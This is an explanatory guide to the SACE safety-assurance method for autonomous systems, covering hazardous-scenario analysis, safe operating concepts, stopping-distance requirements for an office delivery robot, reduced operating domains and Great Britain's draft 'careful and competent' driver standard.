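"Stop and wait" works only if the robot can stop in time. With the illustrative figures in its ODM, a robot that brakes from top speed 1.5 m from a box will stop in time on a dry floor. On a wet floor it will hit the box at about 0.67 m/s, even if it reacts instantly. The environment state for this decision therefore has to include whether the floor is wet.

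Severity also depends on details that the table leaves out. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a robot driving into an adult might cause a bruise or a cut, while the same impact could break a small child's bones. They let the analyst assign a severity to each outcome but don't ask for a probability.

### When stopping or doing nothing causes harm

Stopping can be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues show this with a driverless car that is about to turn right at a British roundabout, where it has to give way to traffic from the right. The car can enter or wait. If it enters when a cyclist is coming round, it could kill the cyclist. If it wrongly detects a cyclist, it may stop unexpectedly, and the driver behind may run into it.

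The second collision would probably be less severe, but it still belongs in the analysis. It can happen only if a vehicle is close behind, so the environment state has to include following traffic as well as the cyclist. In the office, the equivalent might be somebody pushing a loaded trolley a metre behind the robot, or a crowd trying to get past it during a fire evacuation.

If the team analyses only real objects, the only mistakes it finds will be failures to react. The obvious remedy is a more sensitive detector, which would probably cause more unnecessary stops. If the table also includes unnecessary stops, the team has to weigh the two kinds of mistake against each other.

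Leaving things as they are is also a decision. The insulin pump can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion of insulin. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the pump correctly registers that the patient's blood sugar is rising but maintains the current rate, and the blood sugar could then reach an unsafe level. An analyst who listed only changes as options would miss this hazard.

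Blood sugar isn't naturally binary either. If it can be rising, steady or falling, and the pump's estimate can be any of the three, the four options produce 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. Some of these are worse than the one above. For example, cutting the dose during a spike could kill the patient if they have other health problems or no clinician notices.

### Writing down a hazardous scenario

The analyst writes each dangerous combination as a hazardous scenario in three parts. These are the guidance's own examples:

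| Operating scenario | Environment state | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is following a planned path | A static object is in the path | The robot maintains its speed and direction |
| The car is approaching a roundabout | A cyclist is on the roundabout to its right | The car enters the roundabout |
| The pump is monitoring blood sugar | The sugar level rises | The pump maintains the current infusion rate |

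Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of this form because a belief is only a hypothesised cause. For the robot, this reduces the 16 combinations to eight pairs of a real state and a decision, some of which are harmless. Driving into the object is now the same scenario whether or not the robot detected the object.

Leaving the cause out of the scenario is sensible because the mitigation then has to work whatever the cause. If the scenario were "the robot fails to detect the box", engineers could address it by fitting a better camera, but a robot that detects boxes and ignores them would still be dangerous. Leaving out the cause also covers causes that nobody has thought of yet.

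The decision analysis report keeps the system's beliefs because the developer needs them later to choose a fix. If the system missed a box, the developer needs to improve detection, but if it detected the box and ignored it, the decision logic needs to change. McDermid and colleagues split this follow-up work into an analysis of world model errors that could lead to hazardous decisions and an analysis of decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect.

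The form has a gap, however. SACE defines the relevant states as ones that occur in the operating environment or come from it, but the condition of the system itself can also make a decision dangerous. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, applied the form to a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms handle radioactive samples. In one of their scenarios, the arm is grasping a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and continues the grasp, which could spread contamination. The tool is part of the robot, so the scenario fits only if the analyst interprets "environment" loosely. For the office robot, an unbalanced load raises the same problem. (Failures that the design introduces get their own analysis in Stage 6.)

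### What yes/no beliefs leave out

A yes/no belief can't represent a robot that is partly right. Consider three mistakes that the office robot could make about something in its path:

- **Position:** The robot detects a box but places it 40 cm to the left of where it really is. It steers to the right and hits the box.
- **Class:** The robot takes somebody crouching to tie a shoelace for a bag. It passes as close as it would to a bag, and the person stands up into it.
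- **Prediction:** The robot detects a person and expects them to walk straight on. It moves over to pass, and they turn across its path into an office.

In all three, an object is there, the robot believes it is there, and the robot changes path. The table lists the outcome of that combination as "safe".

The analyst can add more questions, such as whether the object is a person and whether it is moving, but the table grows quickly. Each yes/no state has two real values and two believed ones, so it multiplies the number of rows by four. With five such states and four options, there are 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 rows. At a minute per row, analysing one decision point would take about 68 hours. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) warns that driverless vehicles can have so many potentially hazardous scenarios that they hinder expert analysis.

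Some of these rows are meaningless, because if there is no object, it makes no sense to ask whether it is a person. The analyst can remove them by replacing the two questions with one state that has three values (nothing, a thing or a person), which reduces 64 rows to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

Merging states carelessly can leave out the most important case. The blind-corner table by Osborne and colleagues also includes a static object in the robot's path, but it uses one pair of truth values for the corner and the object together. It therefore has no row for a robot that knows about the corner but not about the object behind it. That is probably the most common way a blind corner causes a collision, because the corner hides the object.

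The table also treats each decision as a single moment. A moving robot may recalculate its path many times a second. In an article on driverless cars, the University of York describes the shortest-term driving decisions as lasting from milliseconds to seconds. A decision to stop may be correct but come half a second late, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels another 0.75 m in that time. Decisions also affect one another, as when the robot swerves round a bag and then has to choose how to pass a person in its new path. Osborne and colleagues list concurrent and consecutive decisions as future work.

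### What STPA and HAZOP would find

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the best-known alternative that also accounts for a system's beliefs. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a practical guide to it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) outlines how the analyst defines the losses to prevent and models who or what controls what. The analyst then identifies unsafe control actions and works out how each could occur.

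*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024), a set of training slides, lists four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a command too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

STPA also assumes that a controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and that this model may be wrong. Thomas (2018) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed after landing at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. The aircraft's software checked for at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the aircraft came down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway, so the software held back the braking systems for several seconds, as its designers had intended. Either method could have found this scenario. In SACE's terms, the system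 decided not to brake because it wrongly believed the aircraft wasn't on the ground, and in STPA's terms, the controller didn't give a necessary command.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide-words such as "no", "late" or "other than" to each element of a design and asks what each deviation would cause. The table compares what the three methods would find for the office robot.

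| Problem | SACE's decision table | STPA | HAZOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives towards a person it hasn't detected | Has a row for it | Stop command not given | "No" applied to detection |
| The robot stops for a phantom with a trolley close behind | Has a row if the analyst includes phantoms | Stop command given when it is unsafe | "Other than" applied to detection |
| The robot stops half a second late | No row | Stop command given too late | "Late" applied to stopping |
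| The robot sets off again before a person has finished crossing | Only if restarting is a separate decision point | Stop ended too soon | "Early" applied to restarting |
| The lift closes its doors on the robot | Outside the robot's own decisions | Found if the control model includes the lift | Found if the design model includes the lift |

STPA deals better with timing and with the other machines and people around the robot. Thomas lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes it can reveal. Omissions are easy to see in SACE's table because anyone can multiply the states by the options and count the rows, whereas an STPA analyst has to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also addresses completeness, describing a newer, more formal procedure that aims, among other things, to provide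 a way to review completeness and find gaps.

A team that follows SACE can get much of the benefit of both by also asking, for every option, what happens if the system does it too late or stops too soon.

### Trials of the method

Osborne and colleagues tried their method on small delivery robots in a three-storey university building, where the robots could use a goods lift and open doors through the building management system. They listed the hazardous scenarios, then ran a targeted HAZOP, applying guide-words only to the points in the activity diagrams that could contribute to those scenarios. The analysis produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building management system and the rest for the robots.

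As a check, they then ran a full HAZOP on every logical point in the diagrams. It ran to 834 lines and took a great deal of time, but produced no further requirements for the robots.

This is encouraging, but the full HAZOP checked the decision table and the targeted HAZOP together, so it doesn't show that the table would have been enough alone. SACE's Stage 2 has no step that corresponds to the targeted HAZOP. That matters because guide-words such as "late" and "other than" could catch errors of timing and class that a yes/no table misses. Both analyses also used the same diagrams, so both would have missed anything the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues had tried the method on only one robot system, in a building they describe as controllable, and they don't claim that the results generalise. They considered STPA when designing the method but report no comparison with it.

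The glovebox project is a second trial, with real hardware but a hypothetical AI system. It isn't fully independent, since two of the SACE authors contributed. Mulvana and colleagues found that the decision analysis, applied as written, produced a large number of outcomes. They rated these by severity and concentrated on those that could harm people rather than inconvenience them. They had already limited the work to four use cases, so they did not analyse the hazards of some of the glovebox's tasks. A sealed glovebox is much easier to control than an office or a street.

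They still considered the analysis worthwhile because traditional methods don't fully cover the consequences of a system's own decisions. They recommend doing it with a team from several disciplines.

There is little evidence beyond these two trials. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) adapts SACE for trains, but it sorts hazards into physical and digital ones and doesn't describe a decision table. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.3 Identifying deciding deviations*, the page of York's online guidance on how decisions can go wrong, contained only the words "To be determined" in a copy from June 2024.

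### Validating the list and filling in the argument

The developer must check that the list includes all the hazardous scenarios and that the analysis considered every relevant agent, ODM element, decision point and outcome. Each scenario must also be clear and detailed enough to write a safety requirement from. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review by a suitably qualified and experienced person, or further analysis, such as simulating the operating scenarios to explore other decisions and outcomes.

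The argument pattern has five claims:

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 | The team has identified all hazardous scenarios associated with the system's operation | G2.2 and G2.3 |
| G2.2 | The team has sufficiently identified potentially hazardous situations | G2.4 and G2.5 |
| G2.3 | Validation provides confidence that the hazardous scenarios are adequate | Validation report |
| G2.4 | The team has correctly analysed the decisions relevant to all operating scenarios | Decision analysis report |
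| G2.5 | The analysis adequately considers the system's interactions with its environment | Decision analysis report |

G2.4 and G2.5 both rest on the decision analysis report. This report can show what the team did, but it is weak evidence that the team did it correctly, because the team that did the analysis also wrote the report. Only the validation report offers an outside check, so the argument depends mostly on G2.3. G2.1 is also worded too strongly in the diagram, where the claim is that the team has identified "all" hazardous scenarios. In the written explanation, the claim is only that the team has identified them sufficiently.

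Mulvana and colleagues found no guidance in SACE on how to confirm that they had considered all the appropriate environmental conditions, and they relied on peer review. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that a hazard analysis is complete and valid if suitably qualified people follow appropriate methods. As in Stage 1, review can't prove that nothing is missing. Any gap in the ODM or the operating scenarios also carries over to the list.

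An assessor can still test the work fairly quickly by choosing one decision point and checking a few things:

- **Are all the rows there?** If the states and options make 16 combinations and the report has nine, the team should be able to explain the other seven.
- **Do the options include carrying on unchanged?** The insulin pump shows why they should.
- **Has the team found a case where stopping is dangerous?** If every stop is "safe", the team probably didn't consider who might be behind the robot or trying to get past it.
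- **Does "safe" hold in the worst conditions in the ODM?** For the office robot, this means a wet floor, a full load and top speed.
- **Do any scenarios name a cause?** "The camera fails to see the box" belongs in the analysis report, because a requirement based on it might address only the camera.

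## Stating what safe operation requires

In Stage 3, the developer turns the list of hazardous scenarios into the safe operating concept (SOC), the specification of safe behaviour for the whole system. The SOC consists of:

- a definition of "sufficiently safe"
- safety requirements for the system as a whole
- if necessary, one or more reduced operating domains (RODs), which are narrower versions of the ODM that apply under stated conditions, such as a sensor failure

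The definition comes from outside SACE, so most of the work in this stage goes into the requirements and the RODs.

### From a dangerous decision to a requirement

In one hazardous scenario from Stage 2, a person is standing in the office robot's planned path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The developer has to rule out that decision and specify what the robot must do instead. If it should stop, for example, the team also has to decide how close to the person it may come. If they choose 0.5 m, the requirement might be: "When a person is in its path, the robot shall stop at least 0.5 m from them."

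Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on behaviour that is visible at the system's boundary. An observer with a tape measure could check the 0.5 m gap without knowing how the robot works inside. A requirement for stronger brakes would belong later, when there is a design to apply it to. If the team put it in the SOC, they might never consider solving the problem with a slower robot or a better sensor.

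Some of the example requirements in the SACE guidance are clearer than others. An autonomous excavator "shall ensure maximum tilting angle is never exceeded", which an assessor can check once someone supplies the angle. An insulin pump's alarms shall not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses, but two nurses could disagree about which alarms are unnecessary. SACE requires the developer to check that every requirement is clear and unambiguous, and the insulin pump requirement would probably fail that check.

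### Sentence templates

SACE suggests writing the requirements with EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which provides five sentence templates. Three of them suit the robot's main hazards:

| Form | Template | Requirement for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response* | When a person is in its path, the robot shall stop at least 0.5 m from them |
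| State-driven | While *state*, the *system* shall *response* | While it is passing a doorway, the robot shall travel at no more than 0.5 m/s |
| Unwanted behaviour | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *response* | If it can no longer detect people more than 3.0 m ahead, then the robot shall slow to 0.5 m/s or less |

The fourth template is for requirements that always hold. Glinz, in *Requirements Engineering I*, gives the example "The control system shall prevent engine overspeed." The fifth begins with "where" and covers optional features, such as a lockable lid that only some robots have. Writers can also combine the keywords.

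The doorway requirement exists because the first requirement is sometimes impossible to meet. If somebody steps out of an office 1 m ahead of a robot moving at top speed, the robot can't stop in time even with a perfect sensor, because it needs about 1.7 m to stop on a dry floor. At 0.5 m/s, it stops in about 0.4 m even on a wet floor, leaving a gap of nearly 0.6 m.

The third requirement describes what the robot can no longer do but not why, so it applies whether the long-range sensor has failed, has dust on it or has lost power.

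A template fixes the structure of a sentence but not the meaning of its words. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a moving robot that must sound a warning whenever a person is present. In an occupied office somebody is nearly always present, so under a literal reading the robot would sound the warning almost constantly. SACE recommends defining such terms in a project dictionary. For the office robot, the dictionary would have to specify whether a person's outstretched arm counts as "in its path", and whether the 0.5 m is measured from the robot's body or from a package that sticks out in front.

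### How far ahead the robot must detect people

The 0.5 m gap is only achievable if the robot detects people early enough. The distance depends on five quantities: the robot's speed *v*, its response time *t*, its guaranteed braking *a*, the speed *u* at which the person is approaching, and the gap *g*. For a person straight ahead, the robot must detect them at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *g*

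The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. The third is how far the person walks while the robot comes to a stop, which takes the response time plus *v*/*a* for braking.

Suppose the robot takes 0.4 s to respond. At 1.5 m/s on a wet floor, where it brakes at 0.6 m/s², it travels 0.6 m before braking and 1.875 m while braking, or about 2.5 m in total. Stopping takes 0.4 + 2.5 = 2.9 s. The table adds the person's movement and the gap. All figures are illustrative.

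| Robot's speed and floor | Person | Robot travels | Person travels | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, wet | Standing | 2.48 m | 0 m | 3.0 m |
| 1.5 m/s, wet | Approaching at 1.5 m/s | 2.48 m | 4.35 m | 7.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s, dry | Approaching at 1.5 m/s | 1.73 m | 2.85 m | 5.1 m |
| 0.5 m/s, wet | Approaching at 1.5 m/s | 0.41 m | 1.85 m | 2.8 m |

(The exact figure in the second row is 7.325 m, so an engineer writing it into a specification should round up.)

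The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the 7.3 m. A team that tested the robot only with a stationary dummy could conclude that a sensor with a range of 3.0 m was good enough. If that robot met somebody who kept walking towards it, the two would collide about a second after detection, with the robot still moving at 1.1 m/s.

The required detection distance also depends on the floor. Unless the robot can tell when a floor is wet, it has to detect people at 7.3 m everywhere. If it can tell, the team could limit its speed to 1.0 m/s on wet floors, which would reduce the distance needed there to 4.8 m. A sensor with a range of 5.1 m would then be enough on both wet and dry floors.

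These detection distances don't belong in the SOC as requirements, because nobody in the corridor can see when the robot detects something. They follow from the gap, the brakes and the response time, and the developer assigns them to the sensors when breaking down the requirements.

The result depends on the assumptions. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds 0.3 m, since the robot and the person are both moving at 1.5 m/s. Somebody jogging towards the robot at 3 m/s would need to be 11.7 m away, which is longer than many office corridors. The formula also covers only the time until the robot stops. A person looking at their phone can still walk into a stationary robot, so the team has to consider that separately.

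### The equivalent rule for cars

For a car that must keep its distance from the vehicle in front, Hawkins and colleagues refer to calculations in a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their rule for two cars travelling in the same direction is

*d* = *vt* + *ct*²/2 + (*v* + *ct*)²/2*a* − *w*²/2*b*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *t* its response time, *c* the most it might accelerate during that time, and *a* the least it will brake afterwards. The front car is moving at speed *w* and brakes at no more than *b*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

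Both formulas add a response distance to a braking distance. In the car rule, the front car's movement reduces the total, because that car keeps moving away while it brakes. In the robot's formula, the person's movement increases the total, because the person is coming closer. The car rule also has no fixed gap, so in the worst case the cars stop just short of touching.

The office robot could use the car rule to follow a cleaning machine down a wet corridor. If both are moving at the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s and the machine brakes at no more than 1.0 m/s², the robot needs to stay 0.6 + 1.875 − 1.125 = 1.35 m behind. But if the machine hits a door frame and stops instantly, the robot will run into it at about 1.2 m/s. SACE therefore requires the developer to validate such assumptions about braking and friction and document them in the safety case.

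The acceleration term is a useful addition because the robot's formula assumes a constant speed until the brakes come on. That is fine at top speed, when the robot can't go any faster, but a robot moving at 1.0 m/s and accelerating at 0.5 m/s² would need 5.7 m on a wet floor, compared with 4.8 m at a steady 1.0 m/s.

### Narrowing the domain, the capability or both

A ROD adds constraints to the ODM under certain conditions, often a failure, so that the system avoids situations it can't then handle. In one of the guidance's examples, a passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors may continue only at low speed, so that it can take its passengers somewhere safe using its short-range sensors.

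If a failure leaves the office robot with only its 3.0 m sensor, it can't safely travel at 1.5 m/s towards people who are walking. A ROD with a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s reduces the detection distance it needs to 2.8 m, which the remaining sensor can cover. The margin is small, because the highest safe speed would be about 0.56 m/s. The ROD also depends on the ODM's limit of 1.5 m/s for people. If somebody jogged towards the robot at 3 m/s, it would need to detect them from 4.6 m away even at the reduced speed.

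Getting into the ROD also takes time. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s on a wet floor takes about 2.1 s and 2.3 m, including the response time. During that time the robot is moving faster than the ROD allows, so the team has to show that the transition is safe.

Limiting the domain isn't the only option. The developer can instead limit what the system does on its own, or combine the two. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the choice with a car that reaches emergency roadworks on a highway, and the last column applies it to the robot with the failed sensor:

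| Strategy | Car at roadworks | Office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | Drives itself at a lower maximum speed | Continues deliveries at up to 0.5 m/s |
| Narrow the capability | Keeps its normal speed but only stays in lane, and the driver does the rest | Moves only while a member of staff steers it |
| Narrow both | Stays in lane only, at a lower maximum speed | Gives up deliveries and returns to the post room at up to 0.5 m/s |

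The first strategy doesn't need a person, but the robot takes three times as long over each delivery and spends more time in people's way. The second works only if a suitable person is available and paying attention. For a single failed sensor, the third is probably best, because it gets the robot out of the corridors and to somebody who can repair it.

A restriction can also create a hazard. In another of the guidance's examples, an insulin pump loses its connection to the patient records system and may not change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. But keeping the rate unchanged while the patient's blood sugar rises is one of the hazardous scenarios from Stage 2. This restriction is therefore safe only if somebody responds quickly enough, and the SOC should state how quickly. (The guidance presents this as a ROD, although it narrows what the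 pump can do more than where or when it operates.)

Waymo's driverless taxis are a real example of a narrowed operating domain. According to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from motorways after several incidents, including three cars that drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. Waymo then suspended all its US motorway rides but kept offering rides on city streets in places such as Las Vegas and Dallas. The regulator and the company imposed these limits after the incidents, whereas a developer using SACE defines a ROD in advance. A ROD for roadworks might not have been enough, because a car has to recognise roadworks before it can apply special rules to them. A motorway ban is less precise but much easier to enforce.

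Developers often don't know about the relevant failures until they have a design to analyse, so SACE expects them to add or revise RODs later.

### Checking the SOC and making the argument

The developer must validate that the requirements are unambiguous and sufficiently mitigate every hazardous scenario, and that the RODs and reduced capabilities are adequate for their conditions. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking developers and operators who know the system for their independent view.

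SACE also suggests simulation, including playing recorded sensor data into a simulation of the system's response. This allows early checks with realistic data, but the recording can't react to what the simulated system does. If the simulated robot brakes earlier than the robot that made the recording, the images will still show the person getting closer as if it hadn't braked early.

The argument pattern has six claims:

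| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1 | The SOC sufficiently mitigates all identified hazardous scenarios | G3.2 for each scenario |
| G3.2 | The risk of a given scenario is sufficiently mitigated if the system meets the SOC | G3.3 and, if necessary, G3.4 |
| G3.3 | The system-level requirements sufficiently mitigate the scenario | SOC justification report |
| G3.4 | The ODM includes the constraints needed to mitigate the scenario (optional) | G3.5, G3.6 or both |
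| G3.5 | The RODs are appropriately defined for the specified conditions | SOC justification report |
| G3.6 | The necessary reductions in capability are defined | SOC justification report |

Because of the "if" in G3.2, this argument doesn't show that the robot actually stops 0.5 m from people. The later stages have to show that.

All the evidence comes from one document, the SOC justification report, so the strength of the argument depends on the quality of that report. For the person standing in the corridor, an assessor should expect to find the stopping calculation, the source of the 0.4 s and 0.6 m/s² figures, and the reason for choosing 0.5 m. A table that only lists a requirement number beside each scenario isn't a justification.

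The argument can also miss conflicts between requirements, because it covers the scenarios one at a time. Suppose the requirement for one scenario is to stop for people in the robot's path, and the requirement for another is never to block an escape route. If the corridor fills with people during a fire evacuation, a robot that follows the first requirement will stop in the middle of the escape route and violate the second. None of SACE's three checks explicitly covers consistency between requirements, so the team should add that check and decide which requirement takes priority.

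### What "sufficiently safe" leaves open

The word "sufficiently" appears in half of the claims above, but SACE leaves its definition to others. Hawkins and colleagues promise detailed guidance in a separate document. They explain that judging what is sufficient involves the law, ethics and stakeholders' tolerance of risk, and that people may accept a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one. The top-level argument has a place for justifying the definition, but SACE provides no pattern for that justification. Stage 3 does not require the developer to validate the definition either.

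Taken literally, the definition requires the office robot to keep the 0.5 m gap every time, but no sensor detects every person. If the robot meets 200 people a day on 250 working days, it has 50,000 encounters a year, and a success rate of 99.99% means about five failures. The engineers can estimate the number of failures, but the definition must also specify how many are acceptable. That depends on how badly the robot could hurt somebody, who might be hurt, and how much the building's occupants benefit from it.

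An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 encounters are with wheelchair users, and the robot fails in one in 100 of these, compared with one in 10,000 of the others. It would then fail about ten times a year, or once in 5,000 encounters, which may look acceptable. But about half of the failures would involve wheelchair users, who account for only 1% of encounters. Hawkins and colleagues mention a proposal to judge driverless cars in specific scenarios, partly to avoid this kind of problem.

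Another common approach is to compare the system with a person. For the robot, the natural comparison is a post-room worker pushing a trolley, but an office is unlikely to have good records of how often trolleys hit people. Driving has far better records and a licensing system, but even there the comparison has proved difficult to define.

### Great Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Great Britain is writing a definition of this kind for self-driving vehicles. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means "to an acceptably safe standard", and the assessment depends on the location and circumstances of the intended travel, much as a SACE safety case depends on the ODM.

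Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

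Before the Act, the Law Commissions had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. According to Hawkins and colleagues, none won a majority. Their account ends with the Law Commissions' 2022 report, even though version 1.1 of SACE came out more than two years after the Act.

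The government published its draft statement on 17 June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department proposes a minimum standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. It argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay the vehicles' arrival. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that don't get tired.

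The department cites Waymo's research as evidence that self-driving vehicles can be safer. The research covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This supports the aim of safer roads, at least for one company in American cities. It supports the other aim less strongly, because the department treats the result as a comparison with the average driver.

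The draft has ten principles based on driving behaviour. Several resemble the contents of an SOC, but a developer would have to add the detail. For a driverless shuttle, this might include:

| Draft principle | What the shuttle's SOC would need to add |
|---|---|
| Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | How early to slow down for a pedestrian near the kerb |
| Adapt driving to road and weather conditions | Maximum speed and following distance on wet and icy roads |
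| Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | Minimum gap when passing a cyclist, a child or a wheelchair user |
| Operate autonomously only within the designed limits | The conditions that trigger each ROD and the response to them |

The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a collision rate the entry test, but the SOC still needs numbers, since a developer can measure a following distance on a test track before the vehicle carries anyone.

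The department also found no clear definition of careful and competent driving in the responses to its call for evidence. It relies on behaviours that people associate with such driving, including smooth control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated lane-keeping systems with drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners. This standard is more concrete, since it at least gives assessors a group of real people to compare the system with.

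Some of the draft's wording is too loose for a safety requirement. Under the sixth principle, a vehicle "should seek to minimise" potential harm when safety risks occur. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, report that their law firm asked for a duty to take active steps to minimise risk. They also objected that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users seems weaker than the careful and competent standard. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, which represents the technology industry, supports both the standard and the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets, but it too asks for further guidance to make the statement clear.

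The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). techUK reported in October that the department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had yet to approve a final statement. A consultation on the wider regulations was expected around the turn of the year. The government said in its 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* that it aimed to have secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027.

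A shuttle developer who starts work before then can use "careful and competent" as a provisional definition, but should record which requirements depend on it. The wording may change before Parliament votes, and the government can revise the statement later. A revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, leaving developers very little time to find out which parts of a safety case it affects.

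## Breaking requirements down and dealing with failures of the design

In Stages 4 to 6, the developer turns the SOC into a design. SACE describes the stages separately, but they form a single loop that the developer goes round at every tier:

1. Derive the tier's safety requirements from those of the tier above (Stage 4).
2. Create a design that can meet them (Stage 5).
3. Analyse how that design could fail and choose mitigations (Stage 6).
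4. Revise the design or the requirements, and repeat.

The loop has no obvious starting point, because Stage 4 takes the tier's design as an input and Stage 5 takes the tier's requirements. In practice, a team has to begin with a provisional design. Hawkins and Kelly advise waiting for a reasonably stable design before writing a tier's requirements, since the team must recheck them whenever the design changes. They also advise considering the requirements from the tier above early, to avoid a late redesign.

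### From the whole robot to its parts

Tier 0 is the whole system, and its requirements are the ones in the SOC. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the lower tiers with a driverless car. Tier 1 consists of sensing, control and actuation. At tier 2, sensing is divided into sensors such as a camera and a lidar, and control into perception, decision and planning. The developer buys the sensors ready-made, so the breakdown of sensing can stop there, but perception needs a further tier for localisation, detection and prediction.

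The office robot can use a simpler breakdown. Its SOC requires it to stop at least 0.5 m from a person in its path. In the worst case from Stage 3, it has to detect the person 7.3 m away and start braking within 0.4 s. The team might divide the work like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part | Requirement at tier 1 | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | When a person in the robot's path comes within 7.3 m, perception shall report their position | 0.2 s |
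| Planning | When perception reports a person in the path, planning shall command a stop | 0.1 s |
| Actuation | When planning commands a stop, the drive shall begin braking, at 0.6 m/s² or more on a wet floor | 0.1 s |

The team has split one requirement into three, allocated each to a part of the robot, and interpreted it for that part. Perception cannot brake, so for perception the requirement to stop becomes a requirement to report.

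The 0.2 s allowed for perception has to cover both the wait for a picture and the time to process it. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the software takes 0.1 s to process each one. If a person comes within 7.3 m just after one picture, the camera takes the next 0.1 s later, and processing it uses up the remaining 0.1 s. If the software must find the person in two pictures before reporting them, the total rises to 0.3 s. The robot and the person approach each other at 3 m/s, so the extra 0.1 s uses up 0.3 m of the 0.5 m gap.

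Bought-in components can also force design changes. If the best available sensor detects people reliably only up to 6.5 m, the team could reduce the robot's top speed to 1.3 m/s, which reduces the required detection distance to 6.3 m. The weakness in perception then imposes a new speed limit on planning. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the team to pass a requirement discovered at a lower tier back up if it concerns other parts of the system, so that the team can allocate it properly. The developer must keep every requirement traceable to the SOC through all these changes.

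### Why links don't show that the intent has survived

To validate a tier's requirements, the developer checks whether each higher requirement would be satisfied if the team implemented the lower ones correctly. The robot's three requirements fail this check:

- The times add up to exactly 0.4 s, leaving none for messages between the parts. If each of the two messages takes 0.02 s, the robot stops 12 cm closer to the person.
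- Perception has to report the person but doesn't have to keep reporting them. If it loses them a moment later, planning may cancel the stop.
- Nothing limits the error in the reported position. If perception places a person 0.3 m too far away, the robot reacts 0.3 m too late.
- Perception has to know who is in the robot's path, but only planning knows where the robot is about to turn.

A traceability table would reveal none of these problems. It would correctly link three requirements to one in the SOC, but it wouldn't show why those three are enough. Hawkins and colleagues ask for an explanation of each relationship and suggest "rich traceability". Dick, Hull and Jackson (2017) describe this in *Advanced Traceability* as capturing the intent of a design in a rationale or narrative. An engineer who had to write out why 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 s are sufficient would have a good chance of noticing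 the missing message time.

Some of the meaning of a high-level requirement stays implicit, so it doesn't contain everything needed to judge the requirements below it. This is partly because the environment is complex and partly because later design decisions call for details that nobody could have known earlier. For example, everyone who agreed the SOC may have taken "person" to include somebody sitting on the floor to fix a printer. If the perception engineers have only pictures of people standing up, they could meet their requirement as they understand it, and the system could still fail to detect the person on the floor.

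### Semantic gaps

SACE warns that intent can be harder to preserve for autonomous systems because of large "semantic gaps". Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, define a semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do, much of it implicit or ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers build from. They attribute these gaps to an environment too complex and changeable to specify fully, a system that is itself complex and unpredictable, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

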